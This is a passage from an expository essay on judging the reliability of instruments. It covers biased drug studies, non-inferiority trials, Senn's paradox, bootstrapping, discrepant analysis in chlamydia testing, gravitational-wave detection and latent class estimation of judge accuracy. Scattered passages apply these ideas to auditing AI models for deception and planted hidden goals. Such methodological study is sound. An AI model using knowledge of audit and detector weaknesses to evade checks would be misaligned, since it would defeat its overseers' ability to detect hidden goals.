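A fault can also be partial. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes consider drug studies with a sponsor who wants a favourable result. In their model, a biased study tends to report that the drug works but may still report that it doesn't, and an unbiased study sometimes errs by chance. Suppose an unbiased study reports success for 80% of drugs that work and 5% of those that don't, while a biased one does so for 95% and 30%. If the drug has an even chance of working and the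 study has an even chance of being unbiased, a report of success raises the probability that the drug works to 0.83 and lowers the probability that the study is unbiased to 0.40. It would lower trust in the study whatever the drug's prior probability of working, because a biased study is more likely to report success whether or not the drug works. A report of failure would raise the probability that the study is unbiased to 0.61.

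### When two drugs look the same

An instrument that fails by detecting nothing is a serious problem in medicine, where the instrument is often a whole clinical trial. When a disease is dangerous and an effective drug exists, doctors cannot ethically give patients a placebo, so they compare the new drug with the old one. They may try to show that the two are about equally good (an equivalence trial), or only that the new one is not much worse (a non-inferiority trial). In both designs, success means finding no difference larger than a certain size.

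A trial comparing a new drug with an old one can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the trial could not have found one. A 1985 US regulation warns that similarity can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective". The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) uses the term *assay sensitivity* for a trial's ability to have shown a difference of a specified size between an effective drug and a placebo, had there been a placebo group. If the old drug had no effect in this particular trial, a new drug that matched it perfectly may have had no effect either.

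An effective drug might show no effect in a trial for many reasons. The patients may have had too mild a form of the disease, recovered without help, taken other medicines that had the same effect, or not taken their pills. Chance alone can also produce a null result. The typical medical study that Osimani and Landes describe has an 80% probability of detecting a real effect, so one in five such trials of an effective drug misses the effect even when run correctly.

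Actual failure rates can be much higher. Beta blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack, but the FDA notes that only a few of more than 30 trials in such patients showed a significant improvement in survival or another benefit to the heart. The largest placebo-controlled trial of aspirin in heart attack patients showed no effect, though all the others favoured aspirin. The FDA adds that well-run trials often fail to distinguish effective drugs from placebo in depression, anxiety, insomnia, pain and several other conditions. A trial that found a new antidepressant as good as an old one would therefore be little evidence that the new one works.

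Careless work, such as poor measurements and missed doses, blurs the difference between a trial's groups. In an ordinary trial against placebo, this is likely to make the trial fail, but in a non-inferiority trial it makes the drugs look alike and may give the company the result it wants. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft issued for public comment, likewise states that poor assay sensitivity makes a false finding of equivalence more likely, but not a false finding of superiority.

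### Adding a placebo group

The most direct remedy is to add a placebo group and assign patients at random to the new drug, the old drug or the placebo. Comparing the old drug with the placebo then tests whether the trial can detect a drug that works, because earlier studies have shown that the old drug does. In the terms used for test strips, the old drug is a positive control.

| Old drug against placebo | New drug against old drug | What it suggests |
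|---|---|---|
| Old drug clearly better | About the same | The trial could detect a working drug, and the new drug probably works |
| Old drug clearly better | New drug clearly worse | The new drug is inferior, and its comparison with placebo shows whether it works at all |
| No difference | About the same | The trial missed the effect of a drug that works, so the similarity means little |

Without the placebo group, nobody could tell the first row from the third. The European Medicines Agency also expects the old drug to beat the placebo by roughly as much as it did in earlier trials. This matters because assay sensitivity always refers to a difference of a particular size. A trial that can distinguish the old drug from a placebo may still be too crude to detect that the new drug is 20% weaker.

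The agency calls the three-group trial scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically. It isn't acceptable for a drug that prevents deaths from heart attacks. It may be acceptable if the disease is short-lived or progresses slowly, and if patients can switch from the placebo to a real treatment before they suffer lasting harm.

Researchers then have to rely on earlier trials. To evaluate reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, the FDA pooled all the placebo-controlled trials of an older drug, streptokinase. These showed that streptokinase cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower 95% confidence limit of 2.1. The FDA decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that cautious estimate, so the trial had to rule out a death rate more than 1.05 points higher on reteplase than on streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved the drug.

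The trial measured only the difference between reteplase and streptokinase. It was an inference from older trials that streptokinase was still saving about two lives per hundred patients in this one. The FDA calls this the constancy assumption, and it can become outdated. For example, ACE inhibitors reduced deaths from heart failure in trials where patients took them with the standard drugs of the time. Patients now also take other effective drugs, and the FDA says nobody knows whether adding ACE inhibitors to those would still have the same effect. The FDA acknowledges in its guidance that assay sensitivity "can never be proven in the absence of a placebo group".

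If earlier trials in a disease have been too inconsistent to support the constancy assumption and a placebo can't be used, the European Medicines Agency suggests trying to show that the new drug is *better* than the old one. This is much harder for the company, but a trial that succeeds needs no separate proof that it could detect a difference.

### Senn's paradox

Senn (1993), in *Inherent Difficulties with Active Control Equivalence Studies*, shows how general this problem is. He distinguishes a trial's fairness from its competence. A fair trial treats both drugs alike. Outsiders can check fairness without seeing the results, by asking whether the investigators assigned patients at random and kept everyone from knowing who got which drug. A competent trial can detect a difference between the drugs if there is one.

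Competence is harder to check from outside, because nobody can list everything a trial needs to reveal a difference. The old drug might work well in most people but hardly at all in those who enrolled, because they happen to have the wrong genes for it. The new drug might be dangerous only when taken with a common medicine that the trial's rules exclude. An investigator who studied every previous trial could still miss such problems.

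The only convincing proof that a trial can detect a difference is that it detects one. This leads to what Senn calls the paradox of equivalence trials. These trials aim to find no difference, so a successful one leaves no proof that it could have detected a difference. Detecting one would supply that proof, but the trial would then have failed to show equivalence.

Hiding who got which drug doesn't solve the problem, because an assessor who wants the drugs to look the same can give every patient a similar score without knowing who took which drug. In an ordinary trial, by contrast, an assessor who wants to favor the new drug has to know which patients took it.

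Senn puts the argument into a small probability model in which a trial either reports a difference between the drugs or doesn't. If the drugs differ, a competent trial is very likely to report it and an incompetent one rarely does. If the drugs are the same, both kinds of trial report a difference equally rarely. In his main example, there is a 50% chance that the drugs are the same and, if they differ, a 50% chance that the trial is competent. Either kind of trial has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when the drugs are the same, and an incompetent trial has the same 5% chance when they differ.

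The table shows the results of 400 such trials, assuming the competent ones never miss a real difference. It splits the first 200 trials arbitrarily, because competence does not affect the result when there is no difference to find.

| | Number of trials | Report a difference | Report no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs the same | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| Drugs differ, trial competent | 100 | 100 | 0 |
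| Drugs differ, trial incompetent | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Total | 400 | 115 | 285 |

Of the 285 trials that report no difference, 190 compared drugs that really were the same. A null result therefore raises the probability of equivalence from 1/2 to 2/3, and the trial cannot raise it further. Enrolling more patients makes a competent trial less likely to miss a difference, but the table already assumes that it never does. The 95 misleading results all come from trials with some hidden defect that more patients would not fix.

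A trial that reports a difference is far more likely to be right. The drugs do differ in 105 of the 115 cases, a probability of 0.913. If everyone had been certain from the start that the trial was competent, the probability would have been 0.952, so doubts about competence matter little once a trial has reported a difference.

Suppose the drugs differ. If the trial reported a difference, the probability that it was competent rises from 0.5 to 100/105, or 0.95. If it reported none, the probability falls to zero, because we assumed that a competent trial detects every real difference. If a competent trial detected only 80% of real differences, the probability would fall to 0.17 instead. The better a competent trial is supposed to be at detecting differences, the more a missed difference lowers the probability that this trial was competent.

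This fall to zero assumes that the drugs differ, as does Senn's definition of competence. He sees little meaning in calling a trial competent to find a difference that doesn't exist. If such trials can be competent, and half of them are, the overall probability of competence after a null result is 95/285, or one third, which is still lower than before the trial. Anyone who after a null result still believes that the trial was competent must also believe that the drugs are the same, and the trial gives no independent support for its own competence.

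A null result is not worthless, but its value depends on how much confidence in the trial people bring to it. Write *e* for the prior probability that the drugs are the same and *c* for the prior probability that the trial is competent if they differ. With a competent trial that never misses, and with the two 5% error rates as before, the probability of equivalence after a null result is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *c*))

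With even prior odds on equivalence, a *c* of 0.5 gives Senn's 2/3 probability that the two drugs are equivalent. A *c* of 0.9 gives 0.91, and a *c* of zero leaves the probability at 0.5, where it started. A placebo group helps because it provides evidence for a higher *c* before anyone interprets the similarity between the drugs. Historical trials can also provide this evidence, though less securely. The same question about *c* arises when an audit of an AI model finds nothing.

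Statisticians sometimes respond by swapping the hypotheses. An ordinary significance test assumes that the drugs are equal and looks for strong evidence against this. A non-inferiority test assumes that the new drug is worse by some set margin and looks for strong evidence against that, so a finding of similarity requires evidence. This is better than declaring two drugs equal because a small trial found no significant difference. But the test still relies on the assumption that the trial can reveal differences, and Senn concludes that "no amount of mathematical juggling can remove this distinction".

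### Why a detected difference can vouch for the trial

Senn's asymmetry depends on his model's assumption that incompetence can make a trial miss a real difference between drugs but doesn't make it more likely to report a difference when the drugs are the same. A detected difference is therefore strong evidence that the trial was competent, because an incompetent trial would hardly ever report one.

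Suppose instead that incompetent trials report a difference half the time, whether or not there is one. They are then close to Bovens and Hartmann's randomisers, with an *a* of 0.5. In the same 400 trials, half of them competent, 205 would report a difference. The drugs really differ in 150 of those 205, or 73%. Only 105 of the 205 are competent, or 51%, so a reported difference is almost no evidence that the trial is competent.

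The result is worse if real differences are rare. If the drugs differ in only 10% of trials, 129 of the 400 trials report a difference. Only 30 of these reports are true, and 29 come from competent trials. A reported difference therefore lowers the probability that a trial is competent from 50% to 22%, just as a flag on a transcript from a trustworthy model lowered trust in the detector.

Senn's assumption is usually reasonable for drug trials. If investigators assign patients at random and nobody knows who is taking what, then bad measurements, missed doses and unsuitable patients affect both groups alike. They add noise, and the significance test already limits how often noise will be mistaken for a difference. The FDA accordingly says that interpreting a successful trial against placebo requires no outside information beyond the assumption that the trial was free of bias. That assumption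 is important because patients who guess their treatment from its side effects, for example, may report feeling better as a result, and the trial may then find a difference between two equally ineffective pills.

Senn acknowledges that his model treats competence as all or nothing, although it is a matter of degree. He also notes that the asymmetry depends partly on what a trial is for. A detected difference shows that the drugs differ in at least some patients. If the aim were to show that every patient would benefit, a positive result would also leave the trial's competence in question, because the trial might have enrolled only the kind of patient whom the drug helps.

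Evaluators of AI models often lack the protection that random assignment gives a drug trial. A faulty deception detector may flag honest transcripts because they contain blunt language or cover an unusual topic. A developer who treats a positive finding as proof that the evaluator works therefore assumes that it rarely flags models without the property. Testing that assumption requires negative controls or some other source of known answers.

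## Can an instrument's own results show that it is reliable?

Suppose someone uses only an instrument's own readings to argue that it is reliable. The standard example comes from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel (2000), and *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) retells it. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that happens to be accurate, but she has no reason to think so and no other way to learn how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full. She notes that the reading matches the contents of the tank and counts this as a success for the gauge. On the second day it reads a quarter full, and she counts another success. After ten days the gauge has a perfect record, and she concludes that it is reliable.

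Almost everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, but it is hard to say which step in her reasoning was wrong. Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". The gauge is also reliable, so she is justified in believing that the tank is full. She can deduce from those two beliefs that the reading matches the tank, and generalising from a long record of matches is ordinary induction. Every step is justified under reliabilism, so the conclusion seems to be justified too. Philosophers call reasoning like Roxanne's bootstrapping.

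### A check that could not fail

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum argues that Roxanne's mistake was to run an investigation that could not count against the gauge. Whatever the gauge reads, she will conclude that it matches the tank. He calls this a no-lose investigation and defines it by three conditions. At the outset, Roxanne is not justified in believing that the gauge is reliable. She knows that the investigation will not justify her in believing that it is unreliable. She also knows that if the gauge is reliable, she will end up justified in believing so. Titelbaum holds that an investigation that cannot undermine a claim cannot support it either, so any theory of justification that allows all three conditions to hold together is false.

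He gives the example of a king who has heard that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell the court about his conquests, truthfully if he has had any and with convincing inventions if he hasn't. Every story the jester tells happens to be true. The king has still learned nothing about whether the rumor is true, because a jester with no conquests would have told the same sort of stories.

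Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Roxanne was certain to record ten matches whether or not the gauge worked, so if she began with even odds that it worked, she should still have even odds after any number of days. Now suppose she checks the gauge against a dipstick, which could give a different reading. If a broken gauge would show one of five levels at random, the chance that it would match the dipstick ten times is about one in ten million, so ten matches would be evidence that the gauge works.

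A longer record would not have helped her, and the induction at the end does not cause the problem. In Titelbaum's other version of the story, Roxanne knows in advance that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. Her method would then let her conclude from a single glance that it is always right.

Vogel had considered this diagnosis and doubted it. He pointed out that the process by which people know they are conscious can never show that they are not, yet nobody thinks it defective. Titelbaum replies that everyone who begins such an inquiry is already justified in believing the answer, so the case fails the first of his three conditions, whereas Roxanne's case meets it because she begins in ignorance.

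An instrument's own readings can still expose some faults. If the gauge jumped from full to empty and back while the car was parked, Roxanne would have good reason to distrust it. This is a real test, because a faulty gauge could fail it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports a similar point from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that eyesight would produce many inconsistent beliefs if it went wrong at random. But a gauge that always reads a quarter of a tank too high would pass the test, because its readings are consistent with each other. Titelbaum removes even this limited check by supposing that Roxanne's brother drives the car or adds fuel every day, so she has no idea what pattern to expect.

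### Why some circularity may be unavoidable

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that bootstrapping threatens reliabilism and any other theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know that the source is reliable. Melchior's *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism* sets out one of Cohen's examples, in which someone sees a table that looks red, concludes that it is red, and infers that it is not a white table under red light. The inference is valid, since a red table is not a white one. But a white table under red light would have looked the same, so looking at the table seems a poor way to rule out that possibility.

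The obvious remedy is to require people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it. Roxanne would then have to check her dipstick before using it, and her eyesight before reading the dipstick. Eventually she would run out of new sources and have to return to one she had already used. The ancient Greek sceptics knew this difficulty, now called the problem of the criterion, and concluded that people should suspend judgement. The modern philosopher William Alston argued that nobody can show perception is reliable without relying on perception at some point.

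James Van Cleve concludes that we must allow some circular reasoning or accept that we know nothing. Melchior identifies a third option, denying that people always know what plainly follows from what they know. Roxanne could then know that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, without knowing that the two match. This keeps her from concluding too easily that the gauge is reliable, but few philosophers are comfortable with it.

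If we can't avoid all circularity, we need to know when it does harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes one answer to Michael Bergmann, among others, which is that circular reasoning fails when the reasoner already has a doubt to remove. A man who suspects that he is colour-blind can't reassure himself by looking at more colours. This seems right, but it doesn't cover Roxanne, who doesn't suspect her gauge and simply doesn't know whether it is reliable.

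Alston's complaint also applies to Roxanne's case. A crystal-ball gazer who trusted the ball could draw up an equally good record for it, so such records don't distinguish trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, defends reliabilism with a related point. Each of Roxanne's steps may be reliable, but bootstrapping as a whole is not, because it gives the same verdict on good and bad instruments. If a hundred drivers followed her method and half of them had broken gauges, all hundred would conclude that their gauges were reliable. Vogel objected that almost any process can look reliable or unreliable, depending on how one describes it. Briesen answers that reliabilists have to solve that problem anyway.

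Barnett thinks the mistake came earlier, on the first day, when Roxanne had no right to believe that the tank was full because she had no reason to trust the gauge. Her conclusion ten days later fails for the same reason, and the fact that it is about the gauge itself does not make it any worse.

These disagreements matter less for checking an instrument than for a theory of knowledge. A check can rely on other assumptions as long as it doesn't rely on the one in doubt. Reading a dipstick depends on eyesight, as reading the gauge does, but nobody had questioned Roxanne's eyesight.

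### How chlamydia tests helped mark their own work

Medical researchers used a milder form of Roxanne's reasoning in the 1990s, when they evaluated new tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection. The established method was culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria from a patient's sample. Culture misses infections when the bacteria fail to grow. The new tests copied a stretch of bacterial DNA until there was enough to detect, and they came back positive for many patients whose cultures were negative. Researchers who treated culture as the truth had to count all of these results as false positives, even though some of the patients were surely infected.

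Researchers tried to correct for this with a procedure called discrepant analysis. They ran both tests on every patient and, where the two disagreed, used a third test, often another DNA test, to decide. If the third test contradicted culture, they changed the culture result. If the first two tests agreed, they assumed that both were right and did no further testing. They then recalculated the new test's accuracy from the revised results.

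The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) uses an invented study of 220 people to show what goes wrong. Of the 220, 51 have the condition. The new test detects 44 of them and wrongly flags one healthy person. The new and old tests agree on 211 people and disagree on nine. A perfect third test, given only to those nine, matches the new test's result for eight of them.

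| | True accuracy of the new test | Measured against the old test | After retesting disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 44 of 51 (86.3%) | 40 of 44 (90.9%) | 45 of 46 (97.8%) |
| Specificity | 168 of 169 (99.4%) | 171 of 176 (97.2%) | 174 of 174 (100%) |

The new test actually missed seven people, but the old test missed six of the same seven. Because the two tests agreed on those six, nobody retested them, and the revised results count them as healthy. The new test's one false alarm also goes uncounted, because the old test made the same mistake. Retesting made the sensitivity estimate less accurate, even though the third test made no errors. Hadgu (1996) made this criticism of the chlamydia studies in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, noting that the upward bias remains even when a perfect test settles the disagreements.

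A third test that resembles the new one adds a second bias. If stray bacterial DNA gets into a healthy patient's sample, both DNA tests may detect it. The researchers will then record an infection that culture missed and count the new test's false alarm as a correct result. In the extreme case, a third test that always gave the same result as the new test would settle all nine disagreements in the new test's favour and give it a perfect score, however inaccurate the new test was.

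The FDA points out that even tossing a coin to settle disagreements would make the new test look better. In the example, a coin would raise the agreement from 95.9% to about 98% on average. The procedure can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so it cannot lower the new test's agreement rate. This comes quite close to Titelbaum's no-lose investigation, which is a philosopher's construction.

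Discrepant analysis had defenders. *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* concludes that the method's bias in specificity is small and usually less than the bias from treating culture as the truth. In the FDA's example, too, the specificity estimate was 2.2 percentage points too low against the old test and only 0.6 points too high after retesting. The paper's conclusion about sensitivity is more cautious, because the accuracy of that estimate depends critically on whether culture ever gives a positive result for an uninfected person. If few people in a study are infected, a handful of such errors can noticeably change the count of infections.

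Hadgu (2001) rejected this defence in *Discrepant analysis*. Using a typical published example, he found that the procedure could substantially overstate both sensitivity and specificity. He also objected on principle that a new test should have no part in deciding who has the disease, since researchers use that decision to judge the test. This objection seems stronger than the argument about the size of the bias, because although the bias may be small in one study, researchers can't know that without retesting some of the people they left out.

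Retesting some of those people also fixes the problem. The FDA accepts a design in which researchers apply a true reference standard to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then adjust the calculation for the sampling. In the example, retesting a random half of the 171 people whom both tests had cleared would find, on average, three of the six hidden infections. Doubling the number found gives a fair estimate of the total.

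*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference standard, notes that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis, but researchers still use it. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test*, a study in Chinese hospitals, compared two commercial tests for chlamydia and used DNA sequencing to settle their disagreements. For urine samples, sequencing agreed with the Xpert test in only 3 of 11 disagreements, but after resolving them the study still reports a sensitivity of 100%. Infections that both tests missed could not have lowered that figure, because the tests agreed on those samples.

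AI developers can make the same mistake when they compare an AI judge with human graders. If they recheck only the answers on which the judge and the humans disagree, they will correct some human errors but miss the errors that both share. If they ask a model similar to the judge to settle the disagreements, they will also count some of the judge's errors as correct.

### Weber's detectors and the experimenter's regress

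The chlamydia researchers knew that the infection existed and had other ways of finding it. Physicists looking for gravitational waves had neither advantage. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts these waves, tiny distortions of space that spread out from violent events such as colliding stars. In the 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, built the first detectors for them.

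Weber's main detectors were aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne, hung in a vacuum and fitted with crystals that turned vibrations into a voltage. A passing gravitational wave should make a cylinder ring very faintly, but heat and other disturbances do so all the time. Weber therefore looked for pulses that occurred simultaneously in two cylinders about 1,000 km apart, one in Maryland and one near Chicago. To estimate how many coincidences chance would produce, he shifted one record in time against the other and counted again. In 1969 he reported more simultaneous pulses than chance could explain.

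Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Theorists added that waves as strong as those Weber reported would mean our galaxy was losing mass at an implausible rate. By the mid-1970s, hardly any physicists believed him.

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed many of the scientists involved and argued, in *Changing Order* (1985), that their experiments alone could not have settled the question. A good gravitational-wave detector finds the waves if detectable ones are reaching the Earth and finds nothing if they are not. To judge whether a detector is good, physicists must know whether the waves are there, and to find that out they need a good detector. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. Whenever his rivals failed to detect waves, Weber could reply that their detectors were not good enough, while they could dismiss his pulses as noise.

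Collins contrasted this with building a type of powerful laser. The builders knew they had succeeded when the beam vaporised concrete, and nobody needed a theory of lasers to see it. Without such an agreed sign of success, he thought, scientists break the circle by considering who has a good reputation, whose laboratory they trust and which result fits what they already believe. One of Weber's critics also campaigned against him with unusual force.

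Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes on the history and philosophy of science, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that the physicists had good evidence about the detectors themselves. They could send electrical pulses of known energy into a cylinder and see whether the equipment registered them. Weber's preferred method of processing his data detected these pulses less well than the method most of his critics used. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape from the test pulses. But when critics tried his method on their own data, they still found no waves.

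Franklin also pointed to outright mistakes. A rival found a programming error that had created false coincidences in some of Weber's data. Weber had also reported coincidences between his detector and one at the University of Rochester, but it later emerged that the two laboratories had recorded the time differently, and the supposedly simultaneous pulses were about four hours apart. Weber had unintentionally run a negative control, and his analysis failed it by finding coincidences that no passing wave could have produced.

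Collins did not think that calibration avoided the regress. An electrical pulse is a stand-in for a gravitational wave, and using it assumes that the two affect a cylinder in similar ways. Weber could have rejected the stand-in, and Collins thought that Weber lost much of his room for argument by accepting it. Collins's point about the pulses is fair, because they tested everything that happens after a cylinder starts to ring but could not test whether a wave would make it ring.

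Franklin still has the stronger argument about Weber. The regress would be complete only if finding waves were the sole sign of a good detector, and it wasn't. The four-hour mistake counts against Weber's analysis whether or not gravitational waves exist. It does not show that his rivals would have detected the waves. To show that, they needed the calibration pulses and some theory.

LIGO, a pair of much larger American detectors, first recorded a gravitational wave in 2015. The wave was far too weak for Weber's cylinders to have registered. The discovery confirmed Weber's belief that gravitational waves exist, but it did not show that his instrument was reliable, and his claim to have detected them was almost certainly wrong.

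### The fake signal of 2010

Before that discovery, the teams running LIGO and Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, had tested themselves with a fake signal. These detectors send laser light back and forth between mirrors several kilometres apart and measure minute changes in the distance. The teams can imitate the effect of a wave by pushing the mirrors. They gave a few colleagues permission to do this in secret. Everyone else knew that a fake might come during the observing period, but not whether or when.

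On 16 September 2010 the software picked out a strong signal within minutes. It looked like the signal of two very dense objects, such as black holes or neutron stars, spiralling into each other. It seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so the scientists nicknamed it the Big Dog. They alerted astronomers and spent months checking the data. Like Weber, they shifted the detectors' records against one another in time, and from this they estimated that noise would imitate such a signal less than once in 7,000 years. In March 2011, after they had written a paper announcing the discovery, the colleagues who knew the secret revealed that the signal was fake.

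The exercise was a positive control for almost the whole process of discovery. The mirrors moved, the electronics recorded the movement, the software found it among the noise, and several hundred scientists agreed on what it looked like. Ordinary calibration tests the equipment but can't show whether a large group will recognise a signal when they don't know one is coming. Secrecy mattered because scientists who knew the answer might have adjusted their analysis until they found it, or failed to check it properly.

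A single success is weak evidence of how often the teams would succeed. Teams that could detect only half of such signals would still have had an even chance of detecting this one. The fake also had the shape that general relativity predicts, so finding it did not guarantee that they would notice a wave of an unexpected kind. An auditor who finds a goal that colleagues planted in an AI model has the same two reasons for caution.

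The fake also could not show that gravitational waves exist or that a real one would move the mirrors. The colleagues had pushed the mirrors themselves, so a wave's effect on the detector still rested on theory, as it had with the electrical pulses in Weber's day. Better evidence came on 17 August 2017, when LIGO and Virgo recorded a signal from two colliding neutron stars. A satellite detected a burst of gamma rays less than two seconds later, and within hours telescopes found a new point of light in the same part of the sky. The satellite and the telescopes did not depend on LIGO's mirrors and could easily have seen nothing.

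## Can several fallible evaluators check one another without an answer key?

When instruments that work in unrelated ways agree more often than expected by chance, they are probably responding to the same thing. Statisticians have built on this idea a method for estimating how accurate several tests are, and how common a condition is, without knowing the right answer for any case. The method works well if the tests err independently, but the results often can't show whether they do.

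### Counting data against unknowns

A single test in one population gives one number, the rate of positive results, but there are three unknowns, which are the prevalence and the test's sensitivity and specificity. If everyone also takes a second test, each person has one of four patterns of results: both positive, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four shares add up to 100%, so three of them are independent. But the second test has its own sensitivity and specificity, so there are now five unknowns, still two more than the data can determine.

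Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, got enough data to estimate the error rates by giving the same two tests to a second population with a different prevalence of the condition. This adds three numbers and only one unknown, the second population's prevalence. Adding a third test in the original population also works, because three tests have eight possible result patterns, and seven of the pattern frequencies are independent.

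| Design | Independent numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One test, one population | 1 | 3 |
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four tests, one population | 15 | 9 |

R tests in S populations give (2^R − 1) × S numbers for 2R + S unknowns. A single test gives S numbers for S + 2 unknowns, so adding populations never helps.

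These counts depend on four assumptions:

- The prevalences differ between the populations. If they are equal, the second population only repeats the first.
- Each test is equally accurate in every population. Otherwise two tests in two populations would have ten unknowns, not six.
- The tests have *conditional independence*. Among people with the condition, one test's missing someone doesn't make the other test any more or less likely to miss that person, and the same goes for false alarms among people without it.
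- Each test is better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than one.

### Three judges and 1,000 answers

An invented example shows how the method estimates accuracy from agreement. Three AI judges, A, B and C, read the same 1,000 answers, for which nobody has an answer key, and flag the ones they consider wrong.

| Judges that flag the answer | Answers |
|---|---|
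| A, B and C | 112 |
| A and B only | 48 |
| A and C only | 43 |
| B and C only | 48 |
| A only | 57 |
| B only | 112 |
| C only | 147 |
| None | 433 |

Judge A flags 260 answers, B flags 320 and C flags 350. If A's and B's verdicts were unrelated, both would flag 0.26 × 0.32 = 8.32% of the answers. They both flag 16%, an excess of 0.0768. The excess is 0.0640 for A and C, and 0.0480 for B and C.

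Under conditional independence, the only reason for an excess is that both judges respond to whether the answer is wrong. Its size therefore depends on how well each judge separates wrong answers from right ones, which is Youden's J, and on how mixed the batch is. With π for the share of wrong answers,

excess for A and B = π(1 − π) × J_A × J_B

and likewise for the other pairs. That makes three equations for four unknowns, π and the three values of J. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, get the fourth equation from all three judges together. Score each verdict 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag, subtract the judge's average, multiply the three results for each answer, and average over all the answers. This gives a number T, and

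T = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) × J_A × J_B × J_C

Here T is 0.02304. Squaring it and dividing by the product of the three excesses cancels the Js and leaves (1 − 2π)² / [π(1 − π)], which equals 2.25. Because (1 − 2π)² equals 1 − 4π(1 − π), π(1 − π) = 1/6.25 = 0.16. So π is either 0.2 or 0.8. It must be 0.2, because T is positive and the judges are better than chance.

Multiplying A's two excesses, then dividing by 0.16 and by the excess for B and C, gives J_A² = 0.64, so J_A is 0.8. Judge A's flag rate of 0.26 is its false-positive rate plus π × J_A, which is 0.16, so its false-positive rate is 0.10. Its sensitivity and specificity are therefore both 0.90. The same steps give 0.80 for B and 0.75 for C.

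These are exactly the values used to generate the invented counts. A simple majority vote would have flagged 251 answers instead of the true 200. Estimates from a real sample would also have sampling error.

For larger panels, many researchers use a procedure that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 for doctors who disagreed about patients. The procedure can start with the majority's answers. It estimates each rater's error rates against those answers, then recalculates the probable answers with more weight on the better raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Both calculations use a *latent class model*, in which each case belongs to one of two hidden classes and the test results are imperfect signs of which one. Dawid and Skene's procedure also assumes conditional independence.

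### Two skin tests for tuberculosis

Hui and Walter tried their method on results from two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in two groups of people. Of 555 people in a school district in the southern United States, 14 tested positive on both tests and 13 on only one. Of 1,322 people at the Missouri State Sanatorium, 887 tested positive on both and 68 on only one.

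The method estimated the prevalence at 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. It also estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%, with false-positive rates of 0.7% and 1.6%. Hui and Walter could check the miss rates because researchers at the sanatorium had also given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory had confirmed by growing the bacteria. Among these patients, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the estimates.

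This is encouraging, but the check covers only missed cases in a sanatorium, not false positives among schoolchildren. Hui and Walter also advise choosing tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, yet both of their tests rely on a swelling on the arm. Both could miss a patient whose skin doesn't react.

### Why equal counts are not enough

Having as many numbers as unknowns doesn't guarantee a single solution. The results for the 1,000 answers would also fit if 80% of the answers were wrong and all three judges flagged right answers more often than wrong ones, with judge A flagging 10% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* notes that such mirror-image solutions fit the data equally well, and that choosing between them is usually easy because one is far more plausible. The choice is easy for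 a laboratory test with a track record, but it may be harder for an AI judge on questions that nobody can answer.

If two populations have the same prevalence, three of the six numbers duplicate the others, and infinitely many solutions fit. Lewis and Torgerson (2012) warn in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that the method can also perform very poorly when the prevalences are merely similar.

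Choosing two populations with very different prevalence makes the equations solvable, but it can also undermine the assumption that the test is equally accurate in both. Lim and colleagues point out that a test's accuracy often changes with prevalence. For example, infected patients in a hospital are likely to be sicker than infected people in the street, and so easier to diagnose.

Two solutions can also appear that are not mirror images of each other. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, consider a judge that rates every item four times, where the ratings may be correlated. The shares of items with zero to four positive ratings give four independent numbers for four unknowns: the prevalence, the two error rates and the correlation. They prove that for some values two different solutions fit perfectly, even when the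 judge is known to be better than chance. Five ratings give a unique solution in almost every case.

When the counts are exactly equal, no data are left over to check the assumptions either. A model with seven free values can usually match seven numbers whether or not it is right, so a perfect fit is no evidence for it.

### What the tests have in common besides the truth

Conditional independence is the hardest assumption to defend. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons why it fails in medicine. The tests may measure the same substance, or they may all be less sensitive in mild cases, so they miss the same patients.

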